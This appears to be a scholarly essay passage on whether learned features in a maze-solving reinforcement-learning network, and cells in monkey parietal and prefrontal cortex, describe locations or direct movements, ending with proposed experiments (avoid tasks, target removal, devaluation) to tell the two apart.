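Ward's criterion gives the strongest support for a directive reading. She requires a state to make a specific contribution to an outcome through different behaviours. In the resampling experiments, Mini and colleagues stored one set of activations for the eleven channels and substituted it at every position of the mouse in the maze. The same stored marks could therefore contribute to a move up at one square and a move right at another, while the place they indicated stayed the same. The contribution is also fairly specific, because moving the mark changes where the mouse is drawn. One position in the channel covers a patch about one and a half squares wide, which limits the mark's precision. The different moves also compensate for the walls, and compensation was the test suggested earlier for telling real flexibility from the sort that a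 beating heart has.

But a belief would also pass this test if its owner only ever wanted one thing. Suppose a person always wants an umbrella and believes there is one in the hall closet. That belief would bring them to the closet from any room, by whatever route was open. We would still call it a belief, because we know that people can want other things and that the belief would then have other effects. We have seen the maze network use the cheese's position in only one way, so we can't tell whether the channel sets the destination or only represents where the cheese is, while the rest of the network always steers toward it.

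The channel therefore has a good claim to descriptive content on each of these approaches. Ward's criterion also supports a directive role, Millikan's account makes one plausible, and Shea's leaves the question open. Redirecting the mouse can't by itself decide between the readings, so a better test would use a task in which the mouse sometimes has to respond to the same position by doing something other than going there.

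### The pull towards the corner

The mouse's other main destination, the top-right corner of the maze, is a useful comparison because it is an ordinary open square that need not contain anything. When the mouse goes there and the cheese is elsewhere, it finds nothing that a reward ever depended on.

Mini and colleagues also made a vector for this destination, using the difference between the activations for a maze and those for a copy in which the open squares reached higher at the top right. Adding this top-right vector raised the probability that the mouse would go to the corner, even in a maze where it would otherwise have stopped short. Subtracting the vector did not lower that probability. When the researchers added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, each still had its own effect.

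The pull towards the corner could come from a state that describes something. The cheese channel is more naturally seen as describing, and the pull as directing, because the cheese is an object to be right or wrong about, but this may reflect what we find easy to describe more than how the network works. A state that varies with how far the open squares reach could describe the shape of the maze. It could also represent the cheese as somewhere near that corner, which was true in every maze during training and is often false now. On that reading, the mouse goes to the corner because the network misrepresents where the cheese is, perhaps while channel 55 correctly marks it a few squares away. The network would then contain two conflicting descriptions, and nothing would ensure that the more accurate one determined where the mouse went.

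The alternative is that the network directs the mouse to the corner. Such an instruction would have been useful in training because it would have brought the mouse close to the cheese from a long way off. It couldn't have earned the reward alone, since, as a commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues noted, a mouse that only aimed for the 5 by 5 region would still have to find the right square once it got there. Some of the pull towards the corner may not involve a state that varies from maze to maze. A network whose fixed parameters make moves up and to the right slightly more likely would tend to reach the corner without representing it, though the effect of the top-right vector suggests that this doesn't explain all of the pull.

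### The channels that indicate a move

Another researcher later used tools from this project to study the same network's last convolutional layer, just before the layers that produce the action probabilities. The researcher made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The researcher then added rotated copies of both. The activations of channel 121 summed to more than 35 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese began upwards, and to no more than about 10 in the other six. Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right, and other channels seemed to favour left, down or a combination of two directions.

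Channel 55 has high values at the cheese, and these values can stay the same while the mouse moves, as long as the cheese doesn't. The late channels have high values only around the mouse, and these values change whenever the mouse reaches a square where the path turns.

The researcher then looked at decision squares where the sum for channel 73 was above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the path to it led right in 98% of these cases, and right was the mouse's most probable move in 98%. When the cheese was outside that region, right was still the most probable move in 98% of cases, but the path to the cheese led right in only 33%. In most of the remaining cases, the path to the top-right corner led right. Channel 121 showed the same pattern for moves up.

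By the measure of uncertainty used for the signalling games, a high value of channel 73 left about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the move in both sets of mazes. The uncertainty about whether the cheese was to the right rose from 0.14 bits in the first set to 0.91 in the second, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. So the channel kept nearly all of its connection to behaviour but lost most of its connection to the cheese. However, the decision squares were probably nearer the cheese in the first set, and the researcher didn't control for this.

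The channel also influences the mouse's move. The researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This helped because the channel favoured going up, which the mouse seldom needs to do in these mazes.

Even if the late channels are the network's instructions, channel 55 could direct as well as describe. It could specify a destination, while channel 121 specifies one of the steps on the way. Similarly, "get sugar" and the hand command in Shea's example can both be directive.

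The criteria also disagree about whether the late channels only direct. On Shea's criterion they probably do, because they help by producing the right move and earlier states already carry the information about the maze, like the state that drives a left-hand choice in his choice task. On Ward's criterion, a channel that only ever promotes a move up is a trigger, like a motoneuron, and doesn't represent anything to be done. On Millikan's account, it is a very good candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation. In training, the channel was useful because the way to the cheese was up and because the mouse went up, and the final layers have no obvious use for the first fact except to choose that move. When the cheese is elsewhere, the description is false but the mouse still follows the instruction, just as chicks run to a hen's call when there is no food.

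## Have neuroscientists separated a target's location from an intended movement?

Researchers who record from monkeys' brains have had much the same difficulty as those who studied the maze network. The posterior parietal cortex lies between the brain's visual areas and its motor areas. Many of its cells fire when a target appears at a particular place and keep firing until the monkey looks or reaches there. Some neuroscientists think this activity marks where the monkey is attending, and others think it marks where the monkey intends to move. Connolly, Kentridge and Cavina-Pratesi (2015), in *Coding of attention across the human intraparietal sulcus*, wrote that the debate had already lasted four decades.

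Attention and intention don't correspond exactly to description and direction, since an animal may attend to a place because it intends to act there. But if a cell signals where a stimulus is regardless of what the animal then does, the cell's activity is a good candidate for a descriptive state. If the cell signals where the animal will move regardless of where the stimulus was, its activity is a better candidate for a directive state.

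### Why looking at the target can't tell

In a standard experiment, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a light flashes to the left. A few seconds later, the monkey makes a rapid eye movement, called a saccade, to where the light was. Many cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, keep firing throughout the delay if the light was in their response field, the region where a stimulus or the end of a movement makes a cell fire most.

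The light has gone by then, so the cell is not just responding to it. Its activity could represent a memory of where the light was or a plan to look there, and it is hard to tell which because the location is the same. *Thinking in spatial terms*, a review of research on this part of the brain, notes that it is equally hard to tell a plan from attention when the monkey moves towards a visual target.

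Having a monkey keep still does little to separate a target's location from an intended movement, because the monkey can plan a movement that it never makes. In experiments published in 1981, parietal cells did not distinguish between eye movements and reaches. The researchers had trained the monkeys to reach for a target without looking at it, but the monkeys looked at it anyway at the end of each trial, so they may have been planning that eye movement all along.

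*Motor Intention Activity in the Macaque's Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Mazzoni, Bracewell and colleagues, 1996) reports an experiment with two targets. A monkey saw two flashes in sequence and, after a delay, looked at their remembered locations in the same order. If a cell's activity during the delay reflected memory of the latest stimulus, it should have signalled the second location. If it reflected the next planned movement, it should have signalled the first. Activity in most LIP cells matched the next movement, though in some it matched the memory of the stimulus. Of 38 cells, 23 were active even when no stimulus had appeared in their response field.

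After the first eye movement, the second target lies in a new direction relative to the eyes, and cells for that direction begin to fire. Their firing could reflect a plan for the second movement, but one objection is that the brain could instead be updating its memory of where the second flash was, to allow for the eyes having moved.

### Eye or arm?

In *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex* (1997), Snyder, Batista and Andersen instead kept the target's location the same and changed which part of the body had to move. Batista's doctoral thesis, *Contributions of Parietal Cortex to Reach Planning* (1999), reprints the paper and adds further results.

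Two monkeys sat in front of nine buttons. At the start of a trial, the monkey looked at the central button and held it down. Another button then flashed red or green for 150 milliseconds. Red meant the monkey should look at that button, and green meant it should reach for it. After a delay of 1 to 1.6 seconds, the central lights went out and the monkey made the movement in complete darkness. It had to keep its eyes on the centre while it reached, and its hand on the central button while it moved its eyes.

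The researchers had complete data for 652 cells. In 373 of them, activity during the delay depended on the direction of at least one kind of movement. Of those 373 cells, 79 (21%) had activity that depended only on the direction of the eye movement, and 175 (47%) had activity that depended only on the direction of the reach.

A monkey that only has to reach for a target may also plan to look at it, which could make a cell that follows only one of these movements seem to mark the place regardless of the movement. The researchers therefore added a task that made this extra plan unlikely. A red and a green button flashed at the same time on opposite sides, and the monkey had to look one way and reach the other. Of the other 119 cells, 60 turned out to follow only one of the two movements, which raised the total of such cells to 314, or 84%. The researchers didn't use this task with every cell,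 so some of the remaining 59 might have turned out to be specific too.

In LIP, 32 of 47 cells followed the eye movement and 6 followed the reach. In a neighbouring area the researchers called the parietal reach region, 80 of 95 cells followed the reach and 9 followed the eye movement. This clustering by area makes it unlikely that the cells simply preferred red or green. The results also can't be due to reaching needing more attention alone, because then all the cells should have favoured reaches.

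Around the time of the flash, at the start of a trial, only 44% of the 443 active cells distinguished between the two movements in the simpler tasks, compared with 68% during the delay. Batista suggests that the initial choice of movement may happen in the parietal cortex or before it, while the later increase may depend on feedback from elsewhere.

Cells in the reach region also fired weakly when the monkey was only going to look at a target in the cells' response fields. They fired even less when the monkey was also planning to reach the other way. Batista concludes that the weak activity was a weak plan to reach, which forms by default when a target appears and no other reach is planned. If so, the sight of a target can prompt an instruction that the animal doesn't carry out, which is close to what Millikan says about affordances.

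Two smaller observations also suggest that these cells signal the movement. Cells in the reach region responded in much the same way whether a light or a sound indicated the target. And one monkey, before it had learned what the colours meant, spent a day mistakenly looking at green targets and reaching for red ones. A cell recorded in the reach region at the time fired before the mistaken reaches but not before the mistaken looks, so its activity matched the movement the monkey made rather than the one the colour called for. This second observation comes from a single cell, with two errors of each kind.

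Even so, in the tasks with one movement, the monkey always moved to the place that had flashed. So a cell in the reach region might describe a place as having something to reach for, and other cells might turn this description into a plan. But Batista also found that when a monkey had to make a sequence of reaches, the reach region as a whole represented only the next one. If the region's function were to store the places of things to reach for, we would expect it to represent the later targets too.

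### Moving away from the stimulus

The two locations are easier to separate if the monkey has to move away from the stimulus. In an anti-saccade task, a cue such as the colour of the stimulus indicates whether the monkey should look at the stimulus or at the opposite side. The table gives the predictions for a cell whose response field is on the left.

| Instruction | Stimulus | Eye movement | If the cell follows the stimulus | If the cell follows the movement |
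|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look towards | Left | Left | Active | Active |
| Look towards | Right | Right | Quiet | Quiet |
| Look away | Left | Right | Active | Quiet |
| Look away | Right | Left | Quiet | Active |

The predictions differ only in the last two rows. If all four kinds of trial are equally common, the side of the stimulus carries no information about the side of the movement, as with the call to the bird that has young half the time.

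Gottlieb and Goldberg (1999) recorded from LIP during an anti-saccade task. The great majority of cells reliably signalled the stimulus's location, and only a small minority signalled the direction of the coming eye movement. This is roughly the opposite of what the intention theory predicts.

Zhang and Barash (2000) recorded from the same area, but their monkeys had to remember the location before moving. When the monkeys had to look away from the stimulus, the population's activity first followed the stimulus and then the movement. On some of these trials, about a third of the visual cells also gave a brief burst. Zhang and Barash called the burst paradoxical because it came as early as a response to a light but signalled the direction in which the monkey was going to look. They concluded that the switch from stimulus to movement happens within 50 milliseconds of the visual signals reaching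 LIP.

The two results may conflict less than they appear to. If a cell encodes the stimulus's location first and the movement later, researchers will classify it differently depending on which part of the trial they measure, and a task with a delay gives the activity more time to change. *Dynamic spatial coding in parietal cortex mediates tactile-motor transformation* describes it as established that parietal cells first encode where the cue is and later where the movement should end. But timing may not explain all of the disagreement, since Gottlieb and Goldberg found so few cells that signalled the movement.

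The reach region seems to switch sooner and more completely. Gail and Andersen (2006), in *Neural Dynamics in Monkey Parietal Reach Region Reflect Context-Specific Sensorimotor Transformations*, trained monkeys to reach either to a remembered target or to the place directly opposite, while keeping their eyes on the centre. A colour shown from the start of each trial indicated which to do. The researchers tried to work out from the population's activity, moment by moment, where the cue was, where the monkey would reach and which rule applied.

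The researchers found only a weak signal of the cue's position, and only for a short time while the cue was visible. From the end of that period, the activity mainly signalled where the monkey was going to reach. This signal developed later when the monkey had to reach to the opposite side, which fits the fact that the monkeys were 40 to 50 milliseconds slower to start moving on those trials. The researchers could also identify the rule before the cue appeared, so the region already carried information about how to use the cue's location before the monkey saw it.

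*Decoding Movement Goals from the Fronto-Parietal Reach Network* used brain scans in a similar experiment on people to look for the position of the cue and the end point of the reach. Several areas carried information about the end point, and one part of the left parietal cortex carried information about both locations. But a scan combines the activity of a very large number of cells, so that part could contain cells that signal both, or a separate group of cells for each.

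If a cell switches from representing the stimulus to representing the movement, it resembles the place cell in Shea's imagined example, and for the same reason it isn't a pushmi-pullyu representation. But on trials where the monkey looks towards the stimulus, the cell would fire throughout, and a recording might not reveal the change. So a state that appears to represent both at once in an ordinary task may represent them one after the other.

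A cell that signals where the movement will end also need not be directive. The monkey may shift its attention to that place before its eyes get there, so the late activity could still mark where it is attending. Or the cell could describe that side as the one where looking will bring a reward. The rat's state before a lever press raised the same difficulty.

### Where the dispute stands

*No one knows what attention is* calls the choice between attention and intention "a failed dichotomy", because there is good evidence for both. People with damage to the parietal cortex often ignore one side of space, which suggests that the region has a role in attention. It also seems to have a role in planning, since individual cells there respond differently to the same stimulus depending on what the animal is going to do. Temporarily inactivating the region biases an animal's free choices but not its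 decisions based on visual evidence.

Hadjidimitrakis, Bakola and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed Spatial and Movement Representations in the Primate Posterior Parietal Cortex*, likewise conclude that single cells carry a mixture of many different signals and that researchers still dispute how the region is organised. They think this mixture casts doubt on any strict division into areas for eye, arm and hand movements, including the division Snyder, Batista and Andersen drew between LIP and the reach region.

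Brunamonti and Paré (2023), in *Neuronal activity in posterior parietal cortex area LIP is not sufficient*, tested whether activity in LIP is enough to start an eye movement, or saccade. They told monkeys to make a saccade, then sometimes told them to cancel it. The movement-related cells in LIP were equally active whether the monkey made the saccade or cancelled it, so their activity can't be enough to produce one. They consider it largely unresolved whether the parietal cortex causes movements at all.

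This rules out the idea that these cells work like motoneurons, whose firing reliably makes a muscle contract. The cells could still have a directive role, because another part of the brain could stop the monkey from carrying out a plan that LIP continues to represent. A description of the target's location would also stay the same when the monkey cancelled the movement.

### Colour or motion?

A study of a different region, the prefrontal cortex, separates describing from directing more clearly. Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys a patch of moving dots with a red circle on one side and a green circle on the other. Some of the dots were red and some green, and some moved left and some right. Depending on a symbol on the screen, the monkey had to look either at the circle that matched the colour of most of the dots or in the direction most of them were moving.

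Suppose the red circle is on the left, and most of the dots are red and moving right. The monkey should look left if the task is about colour and right if it is about motion. The same evidence can lead to opposite movements, as in the anti-saccade task, but here the monkey needs evidence on some trials that doesn't matter on others.

As a population, the prefrontal cells represented both the colour and the motion of the dots. Their activity varied with colour along one dimension and with motion along another, and it moved further along each the longer the monkey watched. Both kinds of evidence were present in both versions of the task, but only the relevant kind had much influence on the choice.

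Shea concludes from this choice task that a state can direct without also describing. He simplifies the system into three states. The first describes whether colour or motion will be rewarded. The second describes both the dots' main colour and their main direction. The system uses these two to produce the third, which is purely directive, so he finds no pushmi-pullyu representation here. He considers whether the second state might represent only motion in the motion task and only colour in the colour task, but rejects this because the activity that seems unused in one task determines the choice in the other.

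Shea's reading relies on the irrelevant evidence reaching the cells that make the decision. If the brain filtered it out earlier, those cells would have less need for a separate description of both features. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports data incompatible with such early filtering, but notes that several other studies support it. It is also unclear how the symbol has its effect. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found that monkeys' prefrontal activity was fitted equally well by a model in which the context changes how the population processes its inputs and one in which it slightly changes the inputs themselves.

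The answer may also differ between animals. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* found that different rats used different neural mechanisms to solve the same kind of task. If so, an average over several animals could describe a mechanism that none of them uses.

A monkey has to be trained to look away from a light on a signal, and this training could also change what its cells specify, just as the network's feature could change once the mouse sometimes had to avoid the cheese. The monkey's cells might have combined the stimulus and the movement in one state until the training separated them. Recordings from a trained monkey wouldn't show whether this had happened, and an untrained monkey can't do the task. A researcher could save a copy of a network before the extra training and compare it with the network afterward.

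## Which experiments could separate the two roles in one learned feature?

Comparing a network with an earlier copy of itself helps only if the researcher has a test that gives different results for a description and an instruction. Decoding, ablation and clamping usually give the same result for both.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, that learned to predict sequences involving interacting agents. As the predictions improved, linear representations of each agent's beliefs appeared in the activations. This evidence was correlational, so the next experiment injected the belief activations from a different sequence and checked whether the network's predictions moved towards the ones suited to that sequence. Mixing the two sets of activations gave intermediate predictions. These are the usual methods, and they can show that a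 network uses a feature, but not whether the feature describes the world, directs what the network does, or both.

Steering an agent has the same limit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports edits that made an agent carry out chosen plans in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In one set of tests, edits at the third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for similar edits based on an untrained readout. But these success rates don't show whether the edits worked like a new instruction or like false information about the puzzle, since either could make an agent follow a chosen route.

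### A false location or a new goal?

To see why clamping can't distinguish between these, we can write out what each kind of agent does. Let z be the place the feature marks, m_a the square the mouse would reach by making move a, and D(p, q) the length of the path between squares p and q.

If the feature describes, the agent also has a separate, unchanging goal of reaching the cheese. It takes z as the cheese's location, b, and follows this rule:

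b = z; choose the move a that minimises D(m_a, b).

If the feature directs, the agent takes z as its destination, t, and follows this one:

t = z; choose the move a that minimises D(m_a, t).

Once we substitute z for b and t, the agent minimises D(m_a, z) under both rules. An agent that wants cheese and has a false belief about where it is therefore acts like an agent with a new destination. They make the same move in every maze, from every square and for every value of z, so clamping the feature can't distinguish them. Ablation doesn't help either, because removing z leaves both agents without a destination. Real agents choose moves with certain probabilities, but their behaviour is still the same if both turn distances into probabilities in the same way.

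The first rule takes for granted what the agent wants to do about the cheese. If we let g be +1 when the agent should approach the cheese and −1 when it should avoid it, the rule becomes:

b = z; choose the move a that minimises g · D(m_a, b).

If g is always +1, as it was for the maze network, the task is unchanged. When g is −1, an agent with a description moves away from the marked place, while an agent with an instruction still goes to it. The agent with an instruction can therefore behave correctly only if the mark changes.

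### Two places and two tasks

In the simplest experiment, the cheese is at one end of a corridor and a cue signals whether the agent should approach or avoid it. The anti-saccade task has the same design, but in a network the researcher can set the feature as well as record it.

| What the researcher does | If the feature describes | If the feature directs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cheese on the left and changes the task from approach to avoid | The feature still marks the left | The feature changes to mark the right |
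| Clamps the feature at "left" in the approach task | The agent goes left | The agent goes left |
| Clamps the feature at "left" in the avoid task | The agent goes right | The agent goes left |

The first row concerns the producer and the last row the consumer. Behaviour on ordinary trials doesn't reveal either, and a little algebra shows why. Let x be +1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, so that the correct move is to the right when gx is +1. Suppose that the feature is

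z = (α + βg)x,

where α measures how closely it follows the cheese and β how closely it follows the correct move. Suppose also that the later layers turn it into a score for going right,

s = (κ + λg)z,

where κ is a push towards the marked side whatever the task, and λ is a push towards that side in the approach task and away from it in the avoid task. Since g² is always 1, multiplying out gives

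s = (ακ + βλ)x + (αλ + βκ)gx.

One agent could have α = 1 and λ = 2, with the other two numbers at zero. Its feature describes where the cheese is, and its later layers combine this with the task. Another could have β = 1 and κ = 2, again with the other two at zero, so its feature already specifies the move. Both agents have a score of 2gx, so they have the same probability of going right on every trial.

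Under the same algebra, a feature can also have both roles. Suppose a researcher clamps z at different values and finds that the score rises by 3 for each unit of z in the approach task and falls by 1 in the avoid task. These slopes are κ + λ and κ − λ, so κ is 1 and λ is 2. If the agent turns its score into a probability with σ, setting z to +1 sends it right 95% of the time in the approach task and 27% in the avoid task. A pure description with the same slope in the approach task would give 95% and 5%, and a pure instruction would give 95% in both. So this feature works mainly as a description of the cheese, but it also draws the agent towards the marked place when the agent should be avoiding it. The researcher could have learned only that κ and λ add up to 3 from the approach task alone.

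A value of κ above zero shows where to look for directive content, but it isn't enough to establish it on Shea's account, which also requires that the push help to explain the agent's success. A negative slope in the avoid task is also evidence against a pushmi-pullyu representation in Bauer's strict sense, because the network is using the cheese's position without heading for it.

### What recurrent networks do in the two tasks

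In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) in effect ran the recording part of this test. They trained recurrent networks, which have a memory because their activations feed into the next step of computation. In one task, the network received a direction, held it through a delay and then responded in the same direction. Another task used identical stimuli but required a response in the opposite direction. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

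While the stimulus was present, the network's activity moved towards a different stable state in each task. Afterwards, both tasks used the same ring of stable states, and the network's position on the ring depended on the direction of the response. The same stimulus therefore led to opposite points on the ring in the two tasks, as we would expect of a directive feature. Networks that were almost ten times larger and had no noise still shared such structures between tasks, so limited resources did not explain the sharing.

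In a network trained on the first task alone, the ring had no effect on the output during the delay. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into a position where it could drive the output. The ring can therefore hold a direction without producing a movement, which makes it more like an intention than a motoneuron's firing.

Even so, the position on the ring could describe the direction in which a response will be correct. Switching the task input during the delay, after the stimulus has gone, would help to test this. The response should stay the same if the ring already holds an instruction, and reverse if the later computation combines the ring's position with the task. Driscoll and colleagues also trained their networks by comparing the output with a correct answer at each moment. On Butlin's account, features trained in this way can have functions, but the network has no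 goals for them to serve.

The result also depends on when the researcher records the activity. *Training recurrent neural networks with sparse, delayed rewards for flexible decision tasks* (2015) describes a network that learned from reward to respond to two stimuli shown in sequence. Its activity first reflected the stimuli and later the response. If the code that applied at the end of the trial was used to read activity during the second stimulus, that activity seemed to predict the opposite of the actual response. A researcher would therefore have found a description by recording only early activity, or an instruction by recording only late activity. The maze network has no such delay, but the result there depends on the layer, since channels in the middle layers mark the cheese and those in the late layers follow the move.

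The avoid task needs more careful design in a maze than in a corridor, because a maze offers many ways to stay away from cheese. A directive feature could switch to marking any of several places, or stop activating. Rewarding the mouse for reaching the square that mirrors the cheese's position would be better, because each hypothesis then predicts which square the feature will mark.

Researchers can also edit a belief and a desire separately and check that each edit has the right effect. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this with a network that predicts where other agents will go, using one channel for an agent's beliefs and another for its desires. One experiment changes the desire channel while holding the belief channel and the agent's observed path fixed. Another changes the belief channel so that the agent's goal appears closed and similar places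 appear open. A simulator then puts its own agent in the same edited state, which gives an independent standard for the goal the network should predict.

According to the paper, accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that the two channels had separate causal roles. The same design would suit an agent that acts for itself, but the paper's findings don't carry over directly, because the network's "desire" channel represents what someone else wants, and the network can be wrong about that. Both channels may therefore be descriptive for the network itself.

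### Other tests and their predictions

An approach-only agent can't perform the avoid task without more training. Several other tests ask less of the agent, or ask for something different.

| Test | If the feature describes | If the feature directs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | The agent takes a detour | The agent takes a detour if the feature specifies a place, but repeats the blocked move if it specifies a movement | Related changes tried on a language-model agent |
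| Remove the target | The feature disappears | The feature persists | Proposal |
| Let the agent reach the target | The feature persists while the target is there | The feature disappears | Proposal |
| Check for a second reader | The value head uses the marked place on its own account | Only the policy uses the mark | Proposal |
| Devalue the target | The feature stays the same and the agent stops going | The feature weakens, or the agent keeps going | Standard in animals; proposal for the feature |
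| Retrain only the later layers | The network quickly learns a new use for the feature | The network learns a new use slowly or not at all | Proposal; recurrent networks offer related evidence |

Blocking the route follows from Ward's criterion. The researcher should hold the feature at its value from the unblocked maze while the rest of the network receives the new image. Otherwise the wall might change the feature, and we couldn't learn from a detour how the later layers use the old mark. This test separates a feature that specifies a movement from one that marks a place. But both earlier decision rules predict a detour around the wall, so the test can't distinguish a description from an instruction to go somewhere.

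The agent might also fail for lack of ability. The training mazes had no loops, so blocking the path to the cheese would leave no other route, and a maze with loops would be new to the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by first giving a language-model agent standard capability tests. It then changes the grid in ways that preserve the task's difficulty and adds environments with several goals. It also probes the activations for information about the goal before and after the model reasons. If an agent passes the capability tests but stops pursuing its goal when the layout changes, its failure is more informative than that of an agent that couldn't have found the way.

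### Removing the target

The cook and the shopper revealed their different states when they found the shelf empty, and an experimenter can give a network similarly unexpected input. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) uses this idea to define desire. A desire tends to last when a person perceives that it is unfulfilled, and it disposes the person to fulfil it. In Smith's fuller 1994 version, a belief that p tends to go out of existence when the person has "a perception with the content that not p", while a desire that p tends to endure.

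To apply the criterion to a network, an experimenter would remove the cheese in full view and record the feature. The feature should disappear if it means "the cheese is there" but persist if it means "get the cheese that was there".

Letting the mouse reach the cheese should have the opposite effect. Shea reports Imogen Dickie's view that a state directs a system to bring something about only if the resulting behaviour stops once the system detects that it has happened. By this condition, a feature that means "go there" should turn off when the mouse arrives, while one that means "the cheese is there" should stay on for as long as the cheese remains. In a 2004 book, Millikan applies the condition only to purely directive representations, so a pushmi-pullyu representation needn't meet it.

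Shea thinks this condition is too demanding to apply to all directive content. To detect that an instruction has been carried out, a system needs a separate description of the outcome and a way to compare it with the instruction. Many simple systems lack these, although their success clearly depends on what their states bring about. He accepts that a system which acts until two states match can have a pure instruction and a pure description. But if a network's feature stays active after the mouse arrives, that may only mean that the network doesn't compare the outcome with the instruction.

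The removal test also can't distinguish a pure description from a pushmi-pullyu representation, because both should disappear with their target. A hen's food call directs her chicks as well as describing the food, but she should still stop calling when she sees the food disappear. If a representation persisted after its target was removed, that would be evidence of an instruction that doesn't also describe.

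Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's criterion fails even for people. If the contrary perception in his criterion is only an appearance, it often has no effect on belief. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. If the driver must accept the appearance as accurate, the contrary state is itself a belief, and the definition of belief is circular. Saying that the driver takes the appearance as evidence doesn't help, because that is also a belief.

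Sobel and Copp add cases in which beliefs and desires don't respond to evidence as Smith's criterion requires. Fred stays sure that it won't rain even though he agrees that the black clouds make rain look likely. Sue supports a football team but loses interest whenever it starts losing. By Smith's criterion, Fred would merely want it to stay dry, and Sue would merely believe that her team will win. Smith had suggested that some awkward desires show up in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery for the desired thing. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants her team to beat its opponents, which nobody can award her as a lottery prize.

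The criterion is also hard to repair by saying what ought to happen to the states instead of what tends to happen. Sobel and Copp say that such an account must either presuppose the difference between being true and being satisfied or say which other state a belief ought to respond to, which brings back the circularity. They also think that the nature of a belief explains why certain norms apply to it, so the norms can't be what makes it a belief. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) disagrees and defends the norm-based version, though it concedes that philosophers who reject Smith's wider theory of motivation could also accept it.

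The circularity matters less to an experimenter than to someone who wants a definition, because an experimenter can remove the cheese from the image without first deciding whether the network's response to the empty square is a belief. The puddle example is more of a problem, because the network may not register the change or may treat it as unreliable. The Fred example may also be more of a problem, since a feature that persists could be a description that the network is slow to correct.

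A useful control would compare trials in which the cheese disappears from a visible square with trials in which a screen hides the square. A feature that describes the cheese's location well should fade when the square is visibly empty but stay active when the screen hides it, because the screen is no evidence that the cheese has gone. A feature that serves as an instruction to get the cheese could stay active in both cases. If the feature fades equally in both, the network may have a short memory.

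None of this works on a network without memory. If o is the present image, the maze network's feature is simply

z_now = f(o_now),

with nothing carried over from the previous step. When the cheese disappears from the image, the mark disappears too, whatever its role was. The network would have to issue an instruction afresh at every step, and it could do so only from what the image still contained. A researcher could clamp the old mark so that it lasted, but then the researcher would be responsible for its persistence. The test needs a recurrent network, whose feature also depends on an earlier internal state h:

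z_now = f(o_now, h_before).

Even then, updating must have improved the network's performance during training. If the cheese never vanished during training, a mark that remains after the cheese is gone may show only that training never penalised an outdated memory.

### Looking for a second reader

Researchers can use the value head to test for a descriptive role without new training. If a reward of 10 loses 1% of its value with each step of delay and the mouse heads straight for the cheese, the value head should predict about 9.5 when the cheese is 5 steps away and about 7.4 when it is 30 steps away. Researchers can then move the mark from the near square to the far one only along the connections that lead to the value head, so that the policy's input stays the same. If the prediction falls towards 7.4 while the probabilities of the moves don't change, the value head uses the marked place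 independently of the policy.

In many agents the two outputs read the same final layer, so this separation may exist only in the last set of weights. The researcher would then look for a change in the final layer that alters the predicted reward but not the moves. As noted earlier, the value head could also be using the mark as information about where the mouse is heading. In an agent that has learned both to approach and to avoid, cheese could bring a penalty in the avoid task. The value head would then need information about whether the cheese was near, even when the mouse was moving away from it. If that information came from the same feature, the feature would represent the cheese for the value head, rather than the mouse's plan.

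### Devaluing the target

Psychologists have long tested whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for a reward and then paired the reward with a drug that made them ill. When the animals returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything, and those with only moderate training pressed less than before. Pressing had no unpleasant results they could have learned from, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with the reward's new value. An animal that keeps pressing is acting out of habit. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that researchers can use the same test to find out whether a rat that has learned a turn or a place in a maze is still running for the food.

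Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine flexibly with knowledge about the world, and they cite devaluation as a test that relies on this. To apply the test to a feature in a network, a researcher would record the feature's activations as well as the agent's behaviour. If the feature still marks the cheese after devaluation but the agent stops going there, the feature probably describes where the cheese is. If the agent keeps going there, the feature may be working as a fixed instruction. A feature that weakens is harder to interpret, because it could be an instruction that is no longer active or an estimate of how good the marked place is.

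Sensitivity to value doesn't rule out a pushmi-pullyu representation either. In Artiga's example, a rat presses a lever only when it is hungry. Hunger might allow or block this response without the rat ever using the representation for anything else.

A weak devaluation can also make goal-directed actions look like habits, because the person or animal still wants the outcome, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that the devaluation worked. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes to fill up on a liquid food before pressing a lever that no longer delivered any. The food was the flavour the mouse had earned in training on one day and a different flavour on another. The mice ate similar amounts on both days, but those with limited training pressed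 less after eating the flavour they had earned.

Another obstacle is that reward usually has no effect on a network after training, because it isn't one of the inputs. Making the cheese worthless therefore won't change the agent's behavior unless its inputs or weights also change. One solution is to train the agent from the start with an input that works like hunger. Another is to train it outside the maze to associate cheese with a penalty, then freeze its weights and return it to the maze, much as the animals became ill away from the lever. But this extra training changes the weights, so it could alter the feature as well as the agent's preferences.

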